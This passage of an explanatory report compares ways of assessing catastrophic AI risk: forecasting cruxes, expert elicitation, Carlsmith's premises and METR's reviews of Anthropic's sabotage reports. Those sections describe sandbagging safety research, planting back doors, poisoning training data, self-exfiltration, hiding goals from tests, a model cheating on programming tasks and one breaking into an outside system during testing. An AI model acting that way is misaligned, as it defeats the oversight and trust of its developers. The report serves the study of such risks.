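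The 5% is an average over possible answers, so one answer could matter much more. Suppose a worried participant gives the dangerous abilities a 60% chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 26% if they appeared and lower it to 11% if they didn't. A sceptic gives the abilities a 10% chance, and would go from about 0.12% to 1% if they appeared and to 0.02% if they didn't. If the abilities don't appear, the gap between the two falls from about 20 points to 11. If they do appear, the sceptic concedes a good deal, since they now think the danger is eight times as great as before, yet the disagreement measured in percentage points grows to 25.

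The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could align AI, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Progress in many AI capabilities and its near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups. These are among the subjects on which forecasters are building track records fastest, so the easiest records to collect may be among the least relevant to extinction.

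### Different futures or badly chosen questions

One explanation for the weak cruxes is that the groups had different models of the distant future, which events before 2030 could do little to test. The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

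Their estimates were also closer together for a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large animals when humans arrived on their continents. Both starting points are about history, and a benchmark result in 2029 wouldn't show which is the better guide.

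The other explanation is that the participants hadn't found the right questions. Rosenberg and colleagues say they had hoped for better cruxes and invite readers to suggest some. They also didn't ask how the answers to different questions were related. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would close about 40% of it in total. In practice many would overlap, since a model that can avoid shutdown is probably also good at writing and deploying software. The combined effect would therefore be smaller, but nobody has measured by how much.

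Better questions could do only so much. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, if one question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. This favours the first explanation, as does the agreement about when powerful AI will arrive. The conditional tree results fit it too, since their most informative question doesn't resolve until 2050. Still, 22 people searching for eight weeks can't show that no good question exists, and the large improvement over popular platform questions suggests careful searching is worthwhile.

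The forecasts may depend partly on what other people think. Both groups said that a highly informative crux would be whether their peers changed their minds about AI. That can be sensible, because a well-informed colleague may have noticed something others missed. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a whole group can keep its view for years without new evidence.

One reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same, so the worried group's reliance on theory may not reflect a general preference for theoretical arguments. A second reader agreed that this was probably why, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader also thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was strong evidence against the worried group, since people with excellent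 forecasting records had heard its arguments and found them unconvincing. This reader was assuming that a good record on short-run questions makes someone a good judge of long-run AI risk, which the XPT data haven't shown.

Most of the questions from the collaboration will resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much we should then trust the more accurate side about 2100. The participants' reactions may tell us more than their scores, because they have already said how much each answer should change their forecasts. If the sceptics see the demonstrations they asked for and stay near 0.12%, or the worried group gets years of reassuring results and stays near 20%, it will be harder to blame the disagreement on the choice of questions.

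## Structured expert judgement

Most AI risk assessments depend on some numbers that people have to estimate because nobody can measure them or look them up, such as how many more attacks criminals would launch if they had a better model. If a developer emails a few colleagues for estimates, the answers will depend on who had time to reply, how each person read the question and whose reply came first. Structured expert judgement, or expert elicitation, is a family of procedures for reducing these influences. One of the procedures also tests the experts by asking them questions that the organisers already know the answers to.

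### How elicitation works

Organisers start by choosing experts who know different parts of the problem and don't all have the same stake in the answer. A survey of a developer's own staff, such as one METR criticised, fails the second condition.

Organisers also have to write questions that everyone will read in the same way. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran into this problem in *Scalable Delphi*, when they repeated a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand money, with language models in place of human experts. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount paid, $550,000. The organisers wanted estimates of the amount paid when a victim does pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Their estimates differed from the human experts'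 because they had read the question differently. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, one panel's answers came within 6% of the human median.

The experts then answer privately and write down their reasons. Privacy matters most in the first round, because few people will say 60% once a senior person has said 10%. After that round, the experts see one another's estimates and reasons and revise their own. The organisers then combine the final answers.

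The best-known version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. After each round, a facilitator sends an anonymous summary of the answers to the experts, who don't need to meet, and they revise until their answers stop changing much. Touzet and colleagues describe the goal as a reliable consensus. But experts may converge because they have learned something or because they are tired of being the outlier, and a reader can't tell which from the final numbers.

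The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi with two rounds of estimates. Each expert first gives four numbers in private: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons directly, usually in a meeting with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The organisers average the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. Bad arguments are easier to challenge in a discussion than through an anonymous summary, but discussion gives confident speakers more influence.

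Both methods are slow. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and the NRC's 1990 study of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. Neither method, in its basic form, checks whether the experts are any good.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for checking experts. Before the experts answer the real questions, they answer seed questions, whose answers only the organisers know. The organisers then give more weight to the experts who did well. Calleo (2026) sets out the calculation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

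For each question, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used the number of new types of ransomware in the past year as a seed. An expert who answers 20, 60 and 200 thinks there is a 5% chance that the number is below 20, an even chance that it is below 60 and a 95% chance that it is below 200. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many seeds, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in these ranges, from lowest to highest.

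The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from those. If N is the number of seeds, sₖ is the share of true answers in range k and pₖ is the share that should be there, then

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck alone. Scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

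Suppose there are ten seeds, and the answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four ranges. Then

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89

and the score is about 0.83. The table compares this with three other results.

| True answers in each range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

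The expert in the third row was badly overconfident. Six of the ten correct answers fell outside the expert's ranges, when only about one should have.

Experts could avoid overconfidence by always giving enormous ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. For each seed, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that an expert's range k takes up, then

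information score = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

averaged over all the seeds. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. A cautious expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and a bolder one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the seed answers fell 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the cautious expert's four ranges, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the bolder expert's, the products are about 0.19 and 0.002, so the cautious expert gets 99% of the weight. The analyst gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seeds. The combined forecast for each real question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

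### Do the weights help?

Weights tend to perform well on the seed questions used to set them. For a fairer test, Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies in 2017, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions in each study and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 26 studies about once in 1,000 times.

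This is good evidence that seeds can identify better experts, but Colson and Cooke judged the forecasts by calibration times information, which is the method's own measure of success. On the held-back seeds, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but scored higher because they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of the equally weighted forecasts.

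Critics also point out that the calibration score isn't proper, so experts can sometimes improve it by misreporting what they believe. Suppose an expert knows nearly all the answers to ten questions and gives narrow ranges around them. All ten true answers fall inside her ranges, five below her medians and five above. Her score is 0.55, and she could raise it to 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high to contain the answer and another too low. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes a similar point about an expert who knows every answer exactly. If all ten fall just below her medians, her score is 0.001. A high information score would make up for the lower calibration score in the first case but probably not in the second.

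Luck also strongly affects the weights. The scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so two equally good experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.1, which would give the first nine times the second's influence.

Calleo's main concern is that the formula treats the seeds as independent. If the seeds all depend on one development that surprised everybody, a well-calibrated expert will miss many of them at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

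### Seed questions for deceptive alignment

A seed question is useful only if it calls on the same judgement as the question that matters. Someone studying AI could ask what a new model scored on an unpublished test, or how many security incidents a developer recorded last quarter. The answers would show whether an expert follows the field closely and gives well-calibrated ranges. They would be weaker evidence of how well the expert judges the risk of catastrophe, for the same reasons that limit any short-run track record. The seeds would also be far from independent. Like the XPT's benchmark questions, they might all depend on how fast language models improve, so ten might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent questions.

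For deceptive alignment, organisers could ask in what share of test runs a particular model tried to avoid being shut down. But every seed question like this is about misbehaviour that somebody noticed, while the experts' real task is to judge what has been missed. Ideally, organisers would ask how many of 50 models are hiding an aim and already know the answer, but nobody has such a collection of models that became deceptive on their own. Developers can train models to have hidden aims and ask experts to predict how many a test will catch, though an expert who predicts this well might be much worse at judging deception that nobody planted.

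Experts' judgement about catastrophe is even harder to test, because there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. Organisers could ask about obscure accidents in other industries, which would at least test an expert's sense of how often safeguards fail. If they do, they should report the resulting weights as evidence about that skill, and also show the result with all experts weighted equally.

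### Carlsmith's six premises

If nobody can test experts on the whole question, it may help to split it into parts that are easier to think about. The best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six figures to get about 5%.

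Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and most of the reviewers gave their own probabilities. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 77% | 75% |
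| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% |

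Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, although they nearly agree about when powerful AI will be possible. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth premises, which concern alignment and whether humanity could permanently lose control. A reader could not learn this from the two products alone.

The 12 reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would be third lowest on that list. So breaking the question into parts helped locate the disagreement, but the disagreement remained large.

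The main objection to the method is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the answer too low. Carlsmith discusses several ways this can happen. One is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so the error tends to grow with each extra premise. If someone gives 80% to each of six premises that should get 95%, the product is 26% instead of 74%.

People may also fail to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or manageable, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true if it is dangerous and 10% if it is manageable. Each premise then has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But if the first five premises are true, AI is almost certainly dangerous, so the sixth has close to a 90% chance. The correct probability that all six are true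 is about 27%.

There may be other routes to the same disaster, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the 44% that his premises imply. Nate Soares, the reviewer who went above 77%, says in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% is much too low, and argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. This choice of framing makes a large difference. If six things each have an 80% chance of happening, the probability of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires all six and 74% if survival does.

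Carlsmith replies that using few premises, or none, can hide how many things have to happen. This is fair, and it suggests asking for the overall probability in more than one way. When Good Judgment had superforecasters review the report, it asked them about the premises and, separately, about the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI (*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). If a person's two answers differ a lot, at least one needs more thought. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, although none of the premises had been shown to be true or false.

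### Human and simulated experts on cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025) applied decomposition to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. They first estimated these four factors without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder.

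Human experts answered only for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters ran the discussion. Each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of estimates, which may explain some odd answers. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same figure for every task, however hard it was.

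For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, and told it to answer as five imaginary experts. To check its estimates, they also had it estimate the values in the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

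A human expert also checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values, but some problems remained. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense when the more capable model can do everything the other can. For two kinds of attack, the results implied that current AI reduces the risk, partly because the simulated experts' ranges were too narrow. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because eight of the nine risk models rely on a method that gave a very different total in the one case where they could compare it with estimates from people.

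Even if simulated experts agreed with people, that would be limited reassurance, because people disagree with each other. Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated experts with two human panels that had estimated how much AI would help someone develop malware. The human panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The panel simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was only 5 points from one of them, so it was much further from the other.

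Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers, which are effectively seed questions. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, the two leading models they used were off by 4 to 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the other agents' average. This shows skill, but the models' stated ranges contained the true answer only 39% to 80% of the time. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the others. This is worrying because a new model undergoing a risk assessment is usually better than all the earlier ones.

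Five experts simulated by one language model are also no substitute for five real ones. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one language model different personas, its first estimates differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views. Estimates from the same persona on different language models still differed by 4.4 points. Agreement between the personas is therefore little reason for confidence, because it mostly reflects the model they share.

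*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Some had doubts about simulated experts but wanted to explore them, because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well. The most serious concern in the report is circularity, because an AI system would be estimating the risk from the same kind of system. If a model were hiding its aims, its developers could not trust its estimate of how likely that was. Policymakers may also find simulated experts less legitimate than human ones, even if both are equally accurate.

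Some of the problems apply to human experts too. Risk models often treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate all those relationships. Where nobody can check a whole risk model against outcomes, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of it. For instance, researchers could run a controlled trial to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, then compare the result with the experts' judgements about that step.

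*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking a risk model's totals against reported losses. If the model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and reported losses don't change, its builders should find out why. This could work for ransomware, which causes losses every year.

### What 272 experts said

The largest recent elicitation on AI risk took the opposite approach, with many experts and no decomposition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered 24 risks, such as false information and AI-enabled weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic",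 meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Between rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why.

The experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments take no extra precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The XPT's forecasts for 2030 were far lower, but they concerned a disaster about 800 times as deadly as the threshold here and did not count financial losses.

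The study's main weakness is how it recruited participants. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. Suppose the 163 put a risk at 21.5% on average, and the 663 who didn't take part would have put it at 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be about 8%. The study's margin of error for that risk, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't account for this possibility because it reflects only the variation among people who answered.

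The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people often specialise in a risk because they think it is serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. A further 21% of participants dropped out before the end of the third round. If those who found the questions unreasonable were more likely to leave, the later rounds would show more agreement than there was in the original group.

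Readers also can't combine the 24 figures. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 85% chance of at least one by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because one disaster could count under several headings and the risks are probably related. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, so the study has no overall estimate to compare with a combined figure.

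The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a tendency to give high numbers would affect all 24. But the ranking also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI was 20th by severity but eighth when participants named their three greatest concerns. Ten seed questions about AI incidents in the previous year would have made a three-round survey only slightly longer, and would have shown whether the people who gave the highest probabilities were also the best calibrated on questions with known answers.

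## Outside review by critics

The people who write a risk assessment are badly placed to find mistakes in it. They have read it many times, they believe its conclusion, and if they work for the developer, they may want to release the model soon. An outside critic reads it for the first time and can gain a reputation by finding a mistake. If a capable critic searches hard for serious mistakes and finds none, the assessment deserves more trust.

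A clean review from a critic should raise trust in a report more if the critic was likely to find any mistake in it. Suppose readers give a safety report a 30% chance of containing a flaw that would overturn its conclusion. If the critic would find and publish four out of five such flaws, and never condemns a sound report, a clean review lowers that chance to about 8%. If the critic would find only one in five, a clean review lowers it only to about 26%.

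To expose a flaw, critics must know enough to recognise it, have access to the material that reveals it, be independent enough to want to report it, and be free to publish. If each condition holds in four cases out of five, independently of the others, critics expose about 41% of serious flaws. If the chance of a serious flaw was 30% before the review, a clean review then lowers it to about 20%. Even a review by brilliant people can therefore be worth little if the developer chose what they saw.

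If a developer can block a bad review, readers can't tell a report that failed review from one that nobody reviewed. Telling readers that a review is under way helps, because they will notice if it is never published.

### Safety cases and the structure of Anthropic's reports

Critics can review an argument more effectively when it shows its steps. In industries such as offshore oil and nuclear power, operators write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim depends on smaller claims, and the smallest ones depend on evidence such as test results. If one claim is false, a reader can trace which others depend on it.

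Anthropic's reports on misalignment roughly follow this form. The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues came out in October 2025 with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also apply to future models within certain limits.

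In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, separate from the broader *Risk Report* of the same month. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. The model could deliberately do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide back doors in code to help later models, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at another large AI developer, or distort decisions in a major government.

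For each pathway, Anthropic named the factors that make a catastrophe less likely and estimated how strong they are. It also argued against all eight pathways with four general claims about how the model was trained, what Anthropic's tests found, whether the model could have fooled those tests and how much harm it could do under supervision.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a more elaborate argument, with eight main claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment (a set of tests for harmful aims and habits). Anthropic says that each reason alone makes such misalignment only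 "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that the four together make it "very unlikely".

That step works only if the reasons are fairly independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds and each reason multiplies the odds against misalignment by four. Four independent reasons give odds of 256 to 1, or a 0.4% chance of misalignment. But Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models may come from the same kinds of test as its confidence in the new ones. If those two reasons count as one, the odds are 64 to 1 and the chance is 1.5%, almost four times as high. A critic could challenge the claim by asking what the four reasons have in common.

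Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways to cause a catastrophe. No test can establish this, so checking it depends heavily on imaginative critics. Anthropic also included Claude's own review of the assessment. This might catch errors in the reasoning, but Claude's approval shouldn't count for much on whether Claude models hide their aims.

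### Listing what would defeat each step

Some engineers who write safety cases use an idea from philosophy called a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a step in an argument. They list every defeater they can think of for each step, then either rule it out with evidence or leave it on the list for readers to see. METR's objections in its review of the Opus 4.6 report include examples of three types of defeater, though METR did not use the term.

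| Type of defeater | What it is a reason to think | Example from METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim is false | Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long programming tasks, although Anthropic said that its efforts to give the model a good character had been largely effective |
| Undermining | The evidence is wrong | Anthropic's experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task had problems with their method |
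| Undercutting | The evidence is right but doesn't support the claim | The model behaved well in artificial scenarios, but it may have recognised that they were artificial |

An objection can be useful even if it only partly succeeds. METR mostly agreed that Anthropic's efforts to shape the model's character had worked, despite the cheating. The list of objections shows readers which doubts remain, and a new critic can add to it without rebuilding the argument.

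But the number of remaining defeaters is a poor measure of confidence. If an author removes nine out of ten, the last one may still be enough to refute the argument. Nobody can be sure that the list is complete. An author can also make a claim so vague that nothing would defeat it. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, what kind or frequency of bad behaviour would contradict its claim that the model had no dangerous aims.

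A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry also criticised the independent adviser for approving the work without checking it properly.

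### METR's grades for Opus 4.6

METR began its review on 11 February 2026, when Anthropic gave a small team the unredacted report. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR checked the five passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It judged that publishing them would harm Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some of the information in one passage could be made public.

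Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, but it didn't use the veto. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted details. Anthropic let METR tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so they would probably have noticed if no review had appeared.

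METR graded the claims in three ways. For adequacy of information, it considered whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and whether Anthropic could easily have shared more. For analytical rigour, it considered whether the reasoning supported the claim. Finally, it graded whether it agreed that the claim was well supported, using evidence from the report or elsewhere.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
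|---|---|---|---|
| Current training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
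| Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| Overall, the risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

METR graded 15 claims, including one for each pathway. It found significant issues of rigour in eight, but agreed or mostly agreed with 14.

The one exception was the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals. METR agreed that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that is good evidence about the model only if a model with such goals would probably have failed the tests. Suppose the chance of dangerous goals was 5% before the tests. If a model with such goals would pass 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.3%. If it would pass half the time, the chance is still 2.6%. METR therefore also marked down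 the pathways that relied on the assessment, which were general poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and distorted government decisions.

METR also criticised the evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR thought it might also have put pressure on them. Even if we accept the final answers, none out of 16 is compatible with as many as 17% of all staff holding the opposite view.

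Some of METR's grades depend on information that readers can't see. For instance, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the objection. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments on secret side tasks had probably made the model look better at them than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

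Anthropic revised the report in response. METR reviewed the new version in March and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published both reviews and recommended reading the review of the original version. This is good practice, because a report revised with a critic's help makes its authors' own reasoning look better than it is.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR had two main objections, one to each half of Anthropic's argument. It doubted that the tests could rule out bad aims, and it thought Anthropic had provided little evidence that the model's abilities were limited. It still agreed with the rating, partly because it had its own evidence, including measurements of how long a programming task the model could complete. METR also said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic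 new capability demonstrations".

METR had studied Anthropic's reasoning closely, with access that most critics lack, and it still gained confidence from seeing what happened after the release. This counts against judging an assessment by its method alone. A reader who considered only the grades for rigour might have rejected a conclusion that METR thought was right.

But a few weeks without an incident after release are far from ground truth. They are better evidence about a model's capabilities than about its aims, because many users will try to get impressive work out of a new model, while a model with hidden aims may wait to act on them. Suppose the chance of dangerous aims is 2% before release. If a model with such aims would cause a visible incident within weeks 30% of the time, the absence of one lowers the chance to 1.4%. If it would usually wait longer, and cause an incident in that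 time only 1% of the time, the chance stays at about 2%.

The record may also be less clean than it looks. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered this only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but neither METR nor Anthropic could have taken it into account in February.

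The discovery also gives some support to METR's judgement. METR had written in February that there might be undetected misbehaviour similar to the examples it knew about. That was too vague to be much of a forecast, but METR reached it by examining Anthropic's method, before the incident came to light.

METR's scale doesn't fully separate the quality of an argument from the truth of its conclusion. An issue is "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty but doesn't change the main conclusion, and "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. So if METR accepts a conclusion because of other evidence, even very bad reasoning for it can't get the worst grade, "critical".

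### The later reviews

METR's next review, in May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* which argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that it would probably disagree if it had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed in the end because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

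Anthropic gave METR non-public material for this review too, and METR also used some material from the earlier review. A staff survey was again a weak point. METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

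METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that it had not reached its early warning threshold for such a speed-up (a doubling of the pace of progress), but was less confident of this than before.

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. The review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), came out in October. They describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic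 Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

With so little access, Jurkovic and colleagues could examine Anthropic's argument but could do much less to check the facts behind it. They expected future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

METR had far more access for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again accepted that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the warning threshold. Data can largely settle that disagreement. Because this was the only warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself, a company that wanted only praise would have been reluctant to share its data with METR.

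Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. Redaction mattered most for a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

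The extra access therefore helped METR much more than it helped the public. In February METR said the hidden passages had little influence on its conclusions, so readers lost little by not seeing them. In November readers had to take much more on trust. METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it. Readers would particularly benefit from seeing such evidence, because another competent person might interpret it differently.

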